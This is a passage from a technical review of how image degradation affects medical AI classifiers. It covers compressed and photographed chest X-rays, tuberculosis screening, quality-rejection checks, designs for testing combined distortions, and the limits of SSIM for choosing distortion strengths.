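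The flip rate measures how often a classifier changes its answer, not how often it is wrong. With only two possible answers, each flip either makes a right answer wrong or corrects a wrong one. ResNet-50 changed its answer on about 492 images. If 300 of those flips made right answers wrong and 192 corrected wrong ones, accuracy would fall by 108 images, or 1.6 percentage points. Depending on the split, the change in accuracy could have been anywhere from a 7.5-point fall to a 7.5-point rise. Antony and colleagues give no accuracy figures, so the study does not establish how many more patients the networks would have misdiagnosed. A low flip rate also does not prove that a classifier is accurate. A program that always answered "COVID-19" would have a flip rate of zero, and it would be right on 73% of this collection.

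The researchers also examined which parts of the image influenced the predictions. They used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the most influential areas, and a separate network that outlines the lungs. Averaged over the networks, 66% of the original images and 70% of the WhatsApp versions had less than 40% of the highlighted area inside the lungs. Even on the originals, then, the networks were probably relying on something other than the disease. The researchers mention corner labels, soft tissue and scanner settings as possibilities.

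The training data may explain much of this result. The networks learned from only 110 X-rays of COVID-19, and the researchers copied each about 50 times to match the 5,451 X-rays of pneumonia. With so few patients, a network can easily learn incidental features of the images instead of signs of disease.

Antony and colleagues reduced both problems with multi-task learning, training each network to detect COVID-19, recognise four other chest findings and draw boxes around pneumonia. They used no WhatsApp images in training, because a network trained on those might not work well on images from other apps. The average flip rate of ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 fell from 7% to 4.2%. For ResNeXt-50, the share of images where the network's attention was mostly outside the lungs fell from 67% to 32% for the originals and from 68% to 32% for the WhatsApp versions.

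The flip rate fell as the researchers added tasks, but each new set of tasks also brought more X-rays, including over 22,000 that either had boxes marking pneumonia or were confirmed free of it. The extra images may have helped as much as the extra tasks. The improved flip rate is also close to the 4.36% that COVIDNet-CXR-Small achieved without multi-task learning. The shift of attention towards the lungs is more impressive, since it was much larger and also appeared on the original images.

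The researchers sent these X-rays through WhatsApp as image files, so the test doesn't cover degradation from a phone camera. The flip rates also apply only to WhatsApp as it worked at the time.

### Photographs of a screen

With CheXphoto, a tester can measure how photographing a chest X-ray affects a classifier's scores by comparing the original with a real photograph and a simulated one. Phillips and colleagues displayed 10,507 chest X-rays on a monitor and photographed them automatically with a phone on a tripod. After every 250 to 500 pictures they changed the conditions, for example by moving to another room, opening the blinds or turning the phone. A physician photographed 1,000 of the same X-rays with a handheld iPhone, varying the angle and distance. The real photographs are probably tidier than those a busy doctor would take, because the photographers always centred the X-ray and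 kept the lungs in view.

Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *CheXphotogenic*, ran eight leading entries from a public competition in reading chest X-rays, unchanged, on photographs of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. The models' average AUC over five findings fell from 0.871 to 0.856. Their average Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for guessing, fell from 0.588 to 0.560, compared with 0.568 for radiologists. The paper's text gives the average drop in MCC as 0.036, but its table gives 0.029.

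All eight models did significantly worse on photographs than on the originals. Overall, five were still statistically indistinguishable from the radiologists, and three were worse. But seven of the eight did significantly worse than the radiologists at detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

A year later, Kuo, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, found much larger losses. They trained a network on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, and tested it on photographs of X-rays from that collection and from CheXpert, a Californian one. For one of the tests, nine medical residents used their own phones and monitors and were told only to take the pictures as if sending them to a radiologist. The table gives the AUC, averaged over six findings from the published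 results.

| X-rays and photographers | Originals | Photographs, ordinary network | Photographs, recalibrated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, researchers | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| CheXpert, researchers | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| CheXpert, residents | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The paper's text reports 0.75 for the original CheXpert images and an equal result for the recalibrated network on the residents' photographs. However, the results for the separate findings on the original images average 0.77, so the network recovered most, but not quite all, of the loss.

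Kuo and colleagues use "recalibration" to mean training on simulated photographs, not adjusting the scores or the threshold. Their software applied eight distortions, including overexposure, motion blur, moiré and compression, in the order they occur between the monitor and the saved file. The researchers tuned ten settings until the simulated photographs resembled 175 real ones, then trained a new network on nearly 500,000 simulated photographs.

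The researchers compared the recalibrated network, which had an average AUC of 0.75 on their CheXpert photographs, with two networks trained on real photographs. Fine-tuning the ordinary network on 1,759 real photographs gave 0.71, and training a network on those photographs alone gave 0.59. This suggests that a few real photographs may be more useful for setting up a simulation than for training directly. But the recalibrated network learned from all eight distortions together, so the result does not show which were necessary.

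To test the effect of equipment, a physician photographed 202 X-rays with ten setups, nine of them different pairings of phone and monitor under the same lighting. The researchers measured agreement between setups with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 if a network gives each X-ray the same score in every setup. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.39 to 0.77 for the ordinary network and 0.85 to 0.93 for the recalibrated one. The ordinary network's result for a patient could therefore depend considerably on the equipment used.

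### Correcting the camera angle

A photograph contains many distortions at once, but researchers can sometimes undo one and measure how much the classifier's performance recovers. Chong, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this for the camera's position in *Image Projective Transformation Rectification with Synthetic Data for Smartphone-captured Chest X-ray Photos*. A rectangular X-ray photographed from an angle appears as an uneven four-sided shape, and eight numbers can describe the change. They trained a network to estimate these numbers from a photograph so that software could reverse the change before classification.

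Reversing the geometric change raised the classifier's AUC from 0.710 to 0.880 on photographs of monitors and from 0.599 to 0.802 on photographs of films. Most of the recoverable loss was therefore geometric, and the classifier performed fairly well despite the remaining glare, moiré and noise. But this correction also removes the background and makes the chest fill the frame, so the gain is not due to the angle alone. A classifier trained on whole chests may do badly on a small chest surrounded by desk and wall, even if the camera is level.

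Geometry also matters more for some classifiers than for others. The eight models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested reached 0.856 on CheXphoto photographs without straightening and cropping. This correction is still a sensible first step for a developer whose classifier does badly on photographs, because it requires no change to the classifier.

### Photographed films and tuberculosis

Ridhi, Robert and colleagues, in *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* (2024), tested qXR, a commercial product that detects signs of tuberculosis, on X-rays of 1,278 people in Bihar, India. Each X-ray was available as a digital file and as a phone photograph of the printed film. Staff were told to place the film on a light box in a dark room, turn off the flash, hold the phone parallel to the film and keep the entire lungs in view. Three of the researchers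 worked for Qure.ai, which makes qXR.

The study had no laboratory tests for tuberculosis, so the researchers compared qXR with the majority opinion of three radiologists. When the radiologists saw signs of tuberculosis on the digital image, qXR agreed in 92.2% of cases when given the digital file and 90.8% when given the photograph. When they saw none, the figures were 82.1% and 79.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The AUC did fall significantly, from 0.951 to 0.937, but the researchers consider the drop too small to matter clinically.

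The researchers correctly concluded that they found no significant difference, but this does not prove that the photographs did no harm. Before the analysis, they set five percentage points as a clinically significant difference. For people without signs of tuberculosis, the confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 5.9, so the data do not rule out a five-point loss. For people with signs, the largest loss in the interval is 3.2 points.

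The numbers of people with each pair of results show how much individual answers changed:

| | Photograph: signs of tuberculosis | Photograph: no signs |
|---|---|---|
| Digital file: signs of tuberculosis | 678 | 57 |
| Digital file: no signs | 64 | 479 |

The classifier's answer changed for 121 people, a flip rate of 9.5%. This is higher than the rate for seven of the eight networks in the WhatsApp study, although this study reads as reassuring and the WhatsApp study as a warning. The published agreement figures imply that 74 flips turned agreement with the radiologists into disagreement and 47 did the opposite, so agreement fell by only 27 people, or 2.1 percentage points. That small net change may be acceptable for a screening programme, but photographing the film would still have mattered for the 74 people whose results no longer agreed with the radiologists.

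qXR changed its answer more often on difficult images. It did so for about 5% of the 812 people for whom two radiologists gave the same answer on both versions of the X-ray, and for about 17% of the other 466. This fits the margin model, in which a small change in score changes the answer only near the threshold. The radiologists also changed their answers between versions, one for 7% of people and another for 24%. But a radiologist may read the same image differently the second time, whereas software of this kind normally gives the same file the same score. qXR's changes are therefore better evidence that photography had an effect than the radiologists' changes are.

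These films were prints of digital X-rays. A study from Ethiopia and Guinea-Bissau used older, conventional films. It tested qXR on photographs of 498 films from patients with symptoms of tuberculosis. Some of the photographs came from digital cameras, not phones (AuntMinnie, *AI detects tuberculosis on photos of chest x-rays*). The preprint is titled *Mobile phone-based computer-aided chest X-ray detects TB as well as trained radiologists*, and the published version appeared in *Mayo Clinic Proceedings: Digital Health* in 2026 as *Computer-Aided Analysis of Photographed Chest X-Ray Films Performs Well Compared to Trained Radiologists* (Baranwal, 2026, *AI Matches Radiologists in Detecting TB From Photographed Chest X-Rays*).

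Measured against laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, qXR had an AUC of 0.84. The other results were:

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| qXR | 76.5% | 85.9% |
| Radiologist A | 64.7% | 91.9% |
| Radiologist B | 76.5% | 82.3% |

The sensitivities are based on very few patients. They match 13, 11 and 13 cases out of 17, and HealthDay's *AI software was as good as a radiologist at detecting TB* reports 16 patients with positive PCR tests. With 13 of 17 cases detected, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. The data are compatible with qXR being as good as the radiologists, much worse or much better.

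The study also cannot measure the effect of photography, since conventional films have no digital originals for comparison. *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection* (2019), an earlier evaluation in Nepal and Cameroon, reported an AUC of 0.94 for qXR on digital X-rays, also against a laboratory test. The difference between 0.94 and 0.84 cannot all be attributed to photography, because patient selection may also have contributed. The patients in Ethiopia and Guinea-Bissau had either a negative sputum smear or no sputum test, as TB Online's *AI promising in detecting TB from chest X-rays* reports. This excludes patients whose tuberculosis a microscope had already detected, and those patients' X-rays may be easier to read.

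### Why the results differ

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The WhatsApp study counted flips, while most of the photograph studies compared AUCs or agreement with radiologists. Ridhi and colleagues published enough data to calculate both flips and agreement, and in their study a flip rate near 10% accompanied a fall in agreement of only two points. The networks in the WhatsApp study may have lost just as little accuracy, or much more.

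The models tested by Rajpurkar and colleagues lost 0.016 of AUC, while the ordinary network tested by Kuo and colleagues lost about 0.10, averaged over six findings, on both the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR photographs. Kuo and colleagues suggest that earlier work found small losses because it covered only a few findings. The loss does vary by finding. On their MIMIC-CXR photographs, the AUC fell by 0.04 for pleural effusion and by 0.17 for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). But the choice of findings does not account for the whole gap between the two studies. All five findings in the study by Rajpurkar and colleagues were among the six, and for those five alone the ordinary network's AUC still fell from 0.77 to 0.69 on the CheXpert photographs.

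The type of classifier may explain more of the gap. All eight competition models were ensembles, each combining the scores of 8 to 32 networks, while Kuo and colleagues used a single network. If a photograph causes different errors in different networks, combining their scores partly cancels those errors. Running the members of an ensemble separately on the same photographs would test this explanation.

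Training is the best-supported explanation. Kuo and colleagues changed the training but kept the photographs and network design the same, and the AUC on their CheXpert photographs rose from 0.67 to 0.75. Training may also explain the qXR results, since qXR's developers trained it on about 100,000 X-rays, whereas the networks in the WhatsApp study had 110 examples of COVID-19. This comparison is much weaker evidence because the diseases and channels also differed.

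Careful photography probably helps, but the evidence is indirect. Ridhi and colleagues used strict instructions and found small losses in performance, yet the residents in the study by Kuo and colleagues had almost no instructions and their photographs gave slightly better results than the researchers' own. Kuo and colleagues passed all the photographs through an app that straightens documents, which may have made the residents' technique less important, as Chong and colleagues' results suggest it would.

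A misplaced threshold seems unlikely to explain the flips in Bihar, because 57 went from positive to negative and 64 from negative to positive. If photography had mainly pushed scores in one direction, most of the flips would have gone the same way. The balance was similar at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. The threshold may matter more elsewhere. In the evaluation in Nepal and Cameroon, a single threshold performed differently at each site even with digital images, so a clinic that starts using photographs should check its threshold on its own patients.

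The classifiers from 2020 and 2021 are now outdated. The tuberculosis studies are closer to current practice, but both tested the same company's software. Dennis Robert, a Qure.ai employee, is also an author of each study (see, for example, Desita, Tadesse and colleagues, *AI on smartphone captured chest X-rays detects TB comparably to radiologists*).

### Checks that reject poor images

A system can also check the quality of an image before classifying it and withhold a result if the quality is too poor. This should reduce errors among the images it accepts, but patients whose images are rejected still need a diagnosis.

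Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed how clinics in Thailand used Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020). The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it received in its first six months there. Many clinics had no properly dark room, so the photographs came out worse than those the developers had worked with. When the system rejected an image, the clinic had to refer the patient to a specialist, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease, so some patients faced an extra trip and time off work.

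A rejection rate like this can make a system's sensitivity misleading. Suppose 100 people who come for screening have the disease, the system rejects 21 of their images, and its sensitivity is 90% on the rest. It finds about 71 of the 100. If half of the 21 return for another photograph and the system accepts it, the total rises to about 81. Sensitivity calculated only on accepted images would still be 90%. The system would miss more cases if people with the disease were more likely to have poor images, which is plausible in eye screening because cataracts cloud the photograph and are common among older people with diabetes.

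On the telehealth route, checking image quality both on the phone and beside the classifier would catch more problems than either check alone. A check on the phone can prompt the doctor to retake a tilted or blurred photograph while the film is still on the light box, which takes a few seconds. But it runs before the messaging app compresses the image, so it cannot detect the resulting damage. A check beside the classifier examines the final image, but by then the patient may have gone home.

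Either check might have missed the problem in the WhatsApp study, where the compressed images looked much like the originals. A check designed to reproduce a radiologist's judgement of quality will accept distortions that a radiologist cannot see, even if they affect the classifier. To judge whether a check is useful, a tester needs to compare the classifier's errors on accepted and rejected images and report how many patients the check excludes.

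## Choosing which combinations to test

Testing every possible chain of distortions is rarely practical because the number of chains grows very quickly. Testing six distortions individually at five strengths each takes 30 tests. The six distortions form 15 pairs, each with 25 combinations of strengths, so testing every pair takes another 375 tests, or 750 in both orders, since order can change the result. If each distortion can also be off, there are 6⁶ = 46,656 possible chains in one fixed order, including the one with everything off. Allowing every order raises the total to about 13.7 million.

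These counts assume that each distortion occurs at most once. Including a second JPEG save means treating it as a seventh distortion, which raises the total for one fixed order to 279,936.

On a computer that distorts and classifies 100 images a second, testing the 46,656 chains on 1,000 images would take more than five days, and testing them in every possible order would take more than four years. Five days of computing may be practical for a developer, but a competent reader also has to confirm that the chains are label-preserving, and no radiologist could check tens of thousands of them.

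### Copying real chains

The most direct way to choose combinations is to trace an image from the X-ray machine or film to the classifier, record each step and its settings, and test the resulting chains of steps. A hospital might have three chains and a telehealth service a dozen. All of them occur in practice, so the results are relevant to the clinic.

This method misses anything the map leaves out, such as a doctor taking a screenshot when the export fails, or a later app update. To find the step that lowers accuracy, the tester can run the classifier after the first step, after the first two, and so on, which takes only six tests for a chain of six steps. But the step at which accuracy falls may be harmful only because of the steps before it.

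### Full factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of distortion settings. This includes each distortion alone and every pair, so the tester can calculate any interaction between distortions applied in the chosen order. The six distortions above require all 46,656 chains, but if each distortion is either off or at one fixed strength, there are only 2⁶ = 64.

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, ran a full factorial test on 10,000 small everyday photographs. They applied noise, a frosted-glass blur, a brightness change and pixelation in one fixed order, each at six settings, which made 1,296 chains and nearly 13 million images. They looked for chains that did a lot of harm while leaving the images similar to the originals, and kept a chain if no other chain did at least as well on both counts and better on one. Using SSIM to measure similarity, they kept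 27 chains, 18 of which combined two or more distortions and would have been missed by single-distortion tests.

However, some of this was expected because the design contains far more combinations than single distortions. Nine of the 20 single distortions were on the list, compared with 12 of the 150 pairs and 6 of the 1,125 longer chains. Testing only singles and pairs would have found 21 of the 27. With a different measure of similarity, 16 of the 27 chains on the list had three or four distortions, so the case for stopping at pairs depends on the measure. Neither measure indicates whether a radiologist could still make a diagnosis.

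The researchers also tried a guided search, which tests some chains, keeps the best and varies their settings to propose new ones. Across four tasks, two of them in computer programming, it had to test between 35.8% and 89.3% of the possible chains to find the whole list. This reduction in testing is modest, and it may be smaller on other tasks because the researchers tuned the search on these four.

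A full factorial design does not test the distortions in other orders or at strengths outside the chosen settings. Many of its chains are also extreme. In the design with 46,656 chains, a third have all six distortions active.

### Covering arrays

Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings. One of their solutions is a covering array, a set of tests in which every pair of settings appears at least once. For three distortions that are either on or off, four tests are enough:

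| Test | Crop | Resize | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

For three distortions that are each either on or off, a full factorial needs eight tests, but four tests are enough to cover all four on/off combinations of any two distortions. Six distortions with six settings each need at least 36 tests, because any two distortions have 36 combinations of settings and each test covers only one of them. With six settings, exactly 36 tests can cover every pair for at most three distortions, so six distortions need somewhat more, but still far fewer than the 46,656 tests in a full factorial.

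Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) explain in *TestifAI* that the method assumes most failures come from interactions between only a few settings. No test in the table has all three distortions on, so these tests would miss a failure that requires all three.

Covering arrays suit software that either works or fails, whereas a classifier loses accuracy gradually. If the array uses the six settings about equally often, each distortion is off in about one test in six, and a typical test has five active distortions. When accuracy is poor, the tester can't tell which pair is responsible, and one strong distortion may hide the effects of the others. The array also leaves out most of the single-distortion tests that a baseline needs. It works better as a way to find unexpectedly harmful combinations with few tests, provided the tester then tests smaller parts of any chain that has unexpectedly low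 accuracy.

Early work on testing neural networks often aimed to cover the network's neurons rather than combinations of image degradations. *DeepTest* (2017), a study of self-driving cars, found too many combinations of image changes to test them all, and searched for those that activated new neurons. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) then applied combinatorial testing to neural networks. A later survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), describes a method called DeepCT that covers combinations of neurons and may be slow for large models. A test that covers many neurons can still miss distortions that occur in clinical images.

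### Predicting longer chains from pairs

A tester can also measure accuracy on all single distortions and pairs, then use the results to predict accuracy on longer chains. In the TestifAI experiments, three distortions with six settings each gave 216 possible tests. Arif and colleagues measured the 91 tests with at most two active distortions, trained a random forest (a prediction method that averages many decision trees) on the results, and predicted the other 125. On five tasks, none of them medical, the overall error was below 7%. The error was larger for chains with all three distortions in the upper half of the strength scale, where predicted average accuracy was off by as much as 10.9 percentage points.

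For six distortions, the same approach would take 406 tests, including the one on clean images. The experiments covered at most four distortions, so a tester would have to check the predictions for longer chains.

The margin model described earlier shows how such predictions can fail. Suppose every image has a margin between 0.8 and 1.0, spread evenly, and each of three distortions removes 0.3. A pair removes 0.6, so no single distortion or pair causes an error. All three remove 0.9, so half the predictions are wrong. A random forest trained on the results for one or two distortions averages those results, so it can't predict a worse result for three than the worst of them.

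### Random chains

A random design, such as that of Chuah and colleagues, covers many combinations with relatively little testing. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) used a more varied version in *REALIS* to test detectors of AI-generated images. They sorted 35 image changes into eleven groups. For each image, they drew one to five groups, picked one change from each and applied the changes in random order, favoring moderate strengths. They recorded the chain of changes applied to each image, so testers can later compare images with and without a given change. They caution that such comparisons describe whole chains, because several changes occur together.

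Besides hiding a harmful combination in the average, random chains can miss it altogether or put steps in orders that never occur.

Becker and colleagues include both factorial and random chains among the four protocols in the supplement to their taxonomy of image distortions:

| Protocol | What each image receives |
|---|---|
| Round robin | One distortion at one strength, in rotation |
| Cartesian product | Every distortion at every strength, one at a time |
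| Full factorial chains | Several distortions in a fixed, reported order |
| Random chains | Several distortions drawn from different groups |

Only the last two combine distortions, and the taxonomy paper's main results use single distortions. Becker and colleagues chose this to isolate what each strength level means, and they ask anyone who tests chains to state the order. Their random protocol draws from different groups, and all lossy compression belongs to one group. It would therefore not produce a chain with two JPEG saves, which is a drawback for telehealth.

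### Results by chain length

RealDeg-Bench, a test set introduced in *GlobalForge* (2026), can apply the same distortion to an image more than once. Like REALIS, it is for detectors of AI-generated images. It uses seven distortions: JPEG compression, blur, resizing, noise, and changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. For each chain length from one to five, software randomly draws that many distortions for each image and picks each strength at random from a fixed list. Every chain length uses the same 3,375 real and 3,978 generated images.

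The table gives balanced accuracy for DDA, an existing detector, and for two versions of the GlobalForge detector, one using the pretrained network DINOv2 and the other using DINOv3. The last row shows the subtraction baseline, calculated with five times the loss from one step.

| Steps | GlobalForge, DINOv3 | GlobalForge, DINOv2 | DDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 89.3% | 84.8% |
| 1 | 86.9% | 83.5% | 81.4% |
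| 2 | 85.2% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 74.6% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 69.2% | 68.6% |
| 5, predicted | 83.3% | 60.5% | 67.9% |

The baseline is almost exactly right for DDA, but it predicts too little harm for the DINOv3 version and far too much for the DINOv2 version. Multiplying the one-step loss by five also multiplies its sampling error, so a gap of one or two points could be noise, but the nine-point gap for DINOv2 is too large to dismiss. These results are averages over many chains, so even for DDA, particular distortions may interact strongly in ways that cancel out in the average.

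The DINOv2 version was the best of the 14 detectors on clean images but scored ten points below the DINOv3 version after five steps. Gushchin and colleagues also found that the ranking of detectors could change after distortion. A developer choosing between two medical classifiers could therefore pick the worse one by comparing them only on clean images. Several weak detectors in RealDeg-Bench stayed near 50% at every chain length, but only because they were already at chance on clean images.

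The accuracy figures don't carry over to medicine. According to *GlobalForge*, most existing detectors look for faint traces of image generation that blur and resizing easily destroy. The GlobalForge detector is designed to rely on larger structures instead, but distortions may affect signs of image generation and signs of disease differently. The test design carries over better. A medical test can vary the number of distortions applied in sequence, allow repeated compression and record the exact steps for every image. It would need a different list of distortions, since changing the saturation of a grey X-ray has no effect. It would also need more images per combination. Of the 7,353 images with two steps, only about 150 receive JPEG compression followed by a resize, spread across 25 combinations of strengths, or about six images each.

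### A test plan for a remote chest X-ray service

Suppose doctors in remote clinics photograph chest X-ray films on a light box, sometimes crop the picture, and send it through a messaging app to a classifier that detects pneumonia. Films have no digital originals, so the tester starts with digital X-rays with known diagnoses and simulates the rest of the route:

| Step | What controls it | When it happens |
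|---|---|---|
| 1. Glare | Light in the room | Sometimes |
| 2. Tilt | The doctor's position | Sometimes |
| 3. Blur | The doctor's hand and the phone's focus | Sometimes |
| 4. First JPEG save | The phone | Always |
| 5. Crop | The doctor | Sometimes |
| 6. Resize | The app | If the picture is large |
| 7. Second JPEG save | The app | Unless the doctor sends the picture as a file |
| 8. Final resize | The classifier's software | Always |

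Every photograph goes through the phone's save and the final resize, so the tester applies both to every version of an image, including the reference. Each of the other six steps can be on or off.

The first three degradations occur in a fixed physical order. Glare is on the film before its light reaches the phone, tilt changes the shape of the picture as the lens forms it, and a shaky hand or poor focus then blurs it. The app's two steps also have a fixed order, because the app has to save the file last. Only the crop can happen at a different point, since someone at the service might crop the picture after it arrives.

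If each of the six steps is either skipped or applied at one typical strength, there are 64 possible chains. In 16 of them the app resizes a picture without saving it again, which can't happen, so 48 remain. The tester still includes one of those 16, the resize alone, because it is needed to calculate the interaction between resizing and compression. Testing the crop after the app's save as well as before it adds another 16 chains.

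Three pairs deserve tests at all 25 combinations of strengths:

- Resizing and compression, because shrinking can weaken a thin line until rounding erases it.
- Blur and compression, because both remove fine detail and may together use up an image's margin.
- Glare and cropping, because a crop can remove the glare.

The plan also needs each distortion alone at all five strengths, which the next section explains how to choose.

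| Tests | Versions of each image |
|---|---|
| All possible on/off chains | 48 |
| Resize alone | 1 |
| Crop after the app's save | 16 |
| Single distortions at four more strengths | 24 |
| Three pairs at the 24 other combinations of strengths | 72 |
| Total | 161 |

The tester could use 400 X-rays with pneumonia and 400 without, each from a different patient. If the results vary as much as in the invented example with 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for an interaction would extend about three percentage points either side of the estimate, for both sensitivity and specificity. The classifier would run on 161 × 800 = 128,800 images. Glare, tilt and cropping have a random position or direction, which the tester should draw three times, raising the total to at most 386,400. At 100 images a second, that would take about an hour.

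Because a radiologist's time is harder to find, one option is to have a radiologist read just 50 pneumonia images from each of the ten harshest chains, mixed with healthy ones, without seeing the originals. If the radiologist can no longer find the disease after a chain, the tester should report that the chain destroys the evidence, not that the classifier failed. To limit false alarms, the tester should also name the three pairs as the main comparisons before seeing any results, and treat other interactions as tentative until they are checked on new images.

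The 48 chains include every combination of three or more steps that can occur in the usual order, but only at one strength. The plan could miss a failure that occurs only when, for example, blur, resizing and compression are all strong. Testing a few hundred random chains at mixed strengths would take little compute and might reveal such a failure.

### Chains that may never occur

Any simulated test may use chains of degradations that never happen to a real image. REALIS and RealDeg-Bench both generate their chains with software and random draws, not from records of how real images were degraded. A developer could spend months fixing a failure that would never affect a patient, or report a reassuring average over chains that don't occur.

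Simulated chains aren't necessarily harsher than real ones. *GlobalForge* reports that the DINOv3 version classified 79.5% of images correctly after five simulated steps, and 72.9% in a separate collection of images that had passed through several social media platforms. The two collections contain different images, so the gap may not be due to the chains.

A service can find out which chains occur by logging the width, height and last-save step sizes stored in each JPEG it receives. It can then drop simulated settings that never appear and add any it had overlooked. The service can also use the log to weight its results. Suppose accuracy is 88% for one chain, 84% for another and 70% for a third. The plain average is about 81%, but if the chains account for 60%, 30% and 10% of logged images, the expected accuracy is 85%.

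Such a log doesn't record glare or tilt, and the file doesn't store the step sizes of earlier saves, so someone has to estimate all three from the pictures or ask a few clinics to keep notes. Logs also go out of date. *GlobalForge* warns that platforms may change their compression over time, and a messaging app could do so suddenly. The service would need to keep logging and repeat the tests when the settings change.

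A chain that never appears in the log can still be worth testing if it separates the effects of two steps, as the resize alone does in the plan above. The tester should leave that chain out of any estimate of the service's accuracy.

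## Choosing strengths and finding the worst case

After choosing which distortions to combine, a tester has to decide how strong to make them, and that decision can determine the result. The scaphoid classifier in the study by Lin and colleagues was 91.4% accurate at JPEG setting 10 and 76.6% accurate at setting 90, so a developer could truthfully say that compression barely affected it or badly affected it, depending on the setting tested.

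Researchers can base the range of degradation strengths on an existing benchmark, a limit on how much the image may change, the settings that occur in practice, or the point at which expert readers can no longer make the diagnosis.

### Levels from a benchmark

Copying the severity levels of an existing benchmark takes the least work and lets a developer compare results with other people's. But Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the five levels of ImageNet-C for everyday photographs, and a setting in pixels doesn't correspond to a fixed physical size in a radiograph. On a chest image 350 mm wide, a one-pixel blur covers 0.14 mm if the image is 2,500 pixels wide and 1.56 mm if it is 224 pixels wide. A 0.5 mm fracture line would stay almost intact in the larger image and lose most of its contrast in the smaller one.

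The same level can also mean different amounts of change for different distortions. *Complexity-Driven Adversarial Validation for Corrupted Medical Imaging Data* (2026) applied three preset levels of each distortion to twelve MedMNIST sets and measured how easily the distorted images could be told from the originals. The score hardly changed under noise and focus changes but was very sensitive to brightness and contrast. Harm to a classifier can follow the opposite pattern. The retinal classifier described earlier worked well on darker images but failed on noisy ones.

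Benchmark levels are still useful as a common reference, provided the tester also reports each setting in millimetres or grey levels.

### Levels from image similarity

Cui and colleagues defined the levels of their medical benchmark by SSIM so that each level would represent the same amount of damage for every distortion. Images at level 1 have an SSIM between 0.90 and 0.98, and each further level covers a lower band, down to 0.50–0.59 at level 5. Their software finds the strength for each level by binary search. It tries the middle of the possible range, discards the weaker half if the images are still too similar to the originals and the stronger half if they are too different, and repeats until the SSIM falls within the band. Some distortions never reach level 5, so the researchers capped the number of attempts. They do not explain how they scored those distortions at that level.

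SSIM compares two images one small window at a time. *Computed tomography medical image reconstruction on affordable equipment by using out-of-core techniques* (2019) lists the ingredients: the average brightness of each window, the variance of each, and the covariance between them. If the averages are m and n, the variances v and w, and the covariance s, the score for the window is

(2mn + c)(2s + d) / ((m² + n² + c)(v + w + d))

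where c and d are small constants that prevent division by zero. The software then averages the scores of all the windows.

This average can miss the loss of a small finding. Suppose an image has 1,000 windows and a fracture line runs through ten of them. If a distortion erases the line, and those ten windows score 0.2 while the other 990 are unchanged, the SSIM is 0.992. That change is too small to count even as level 1. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025), a review of work on retinal photographs, also warns that SSIM may not be sensitive enough to local changes that could be crucial medical details.

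SSIM can also give a harmless change a low score. According to the review, it drops when an image is slightly misaligned with the original, even if the quality is much the same. For example, if a window contains the stripes 0 100 0 100 and the image moves by one pixel, the window becomes 100 0 100 0. The averages and variances stay the same, but the covariance changes from 2,500 to −2,500 and the score from 1 to nearly −1. Cui and colleagues also used SSIM to set their levels for rotation and sideways shifts, so a shift at level 3 may remove far less evidence of disease than a blur at level 3.

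Such levels can be uneven. In Lin and colleagues' study, the mildly shrunken images and the most blurred images would both belong to level 2, although accuracy on the two sets differed by 17 percentage points.

Radiologists' judgements don't support SSIM as a common scale either. *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Low-Dose CT Image Denoising Algorithms* (2024) says that SSIM and PSNR usually don't match human readers' judgements of medical images, and cites CT and MRI studies in which other measures, such as visual information fidelity, matched them better. *Multi PILOT* (2023), which presents an MRI method, leaves SSIM out of its evaluation for this reason. People still use SSIM because studies with several readers are slow and expensive.

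### Why a quality score may not predict errors

An image quality measure that agreed perfectly with radiologists could still predict a classifier's performance poorly. Drenkow and Unberath (2025) explain in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network* that a quality score and a classifier's answer are separate calculations on the same image, linked only if both rely on the same features. If the score responds to overall sharpness and the classifier to the texture of one bone, the score can fall while the answer stays right, or stay the same while the answer becomes wrong.

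From this, Drenkow and Unberath argue that a quality score gives no further information about the classifier once the image is given. The same is true of any two fixed calculations on one image, so the argument doesn't rule out a correlation across many images. It shows only that a correlation isn't guaranteed, and the experiment has to test whether there is one.

They tested four scores that rate a picture without access to the original, using the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet-C with all 15 distortions at all five levels. They used each score to predict whether each of three classifiers had labelled an image correctly. The AUC of these predictions ranged from 0.48 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. The scores were also poor predictors of the average accuracy for each distortion and level.

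Drenkow and Unberath did not test SSIM, and they extend their conclusion to scores of that type only through the causal argument. SSIM has the advantage of comparing each image with its original. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy rose with SSIM when they pooled many distortions, so SSIM can track average performance for at least one medical classifier. It seems safe enough for spacing the strengths of a single distortion, but not for deciding where the range should end or matching the strength of a blur to that of a resize.

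In the same experiment, Drenkow and Unberath got much better results when they used one network's confidence to predict whether another was right, with an AUC of up to 0.80. A tester could therefore use a second classifier for the same disease to estimate where a distortion starts to do harm, and test more strengths near that point. This method can't set the limit of the range, because it would define an acceptable distortion as one that classifiers can already handle.

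### Settings from real use

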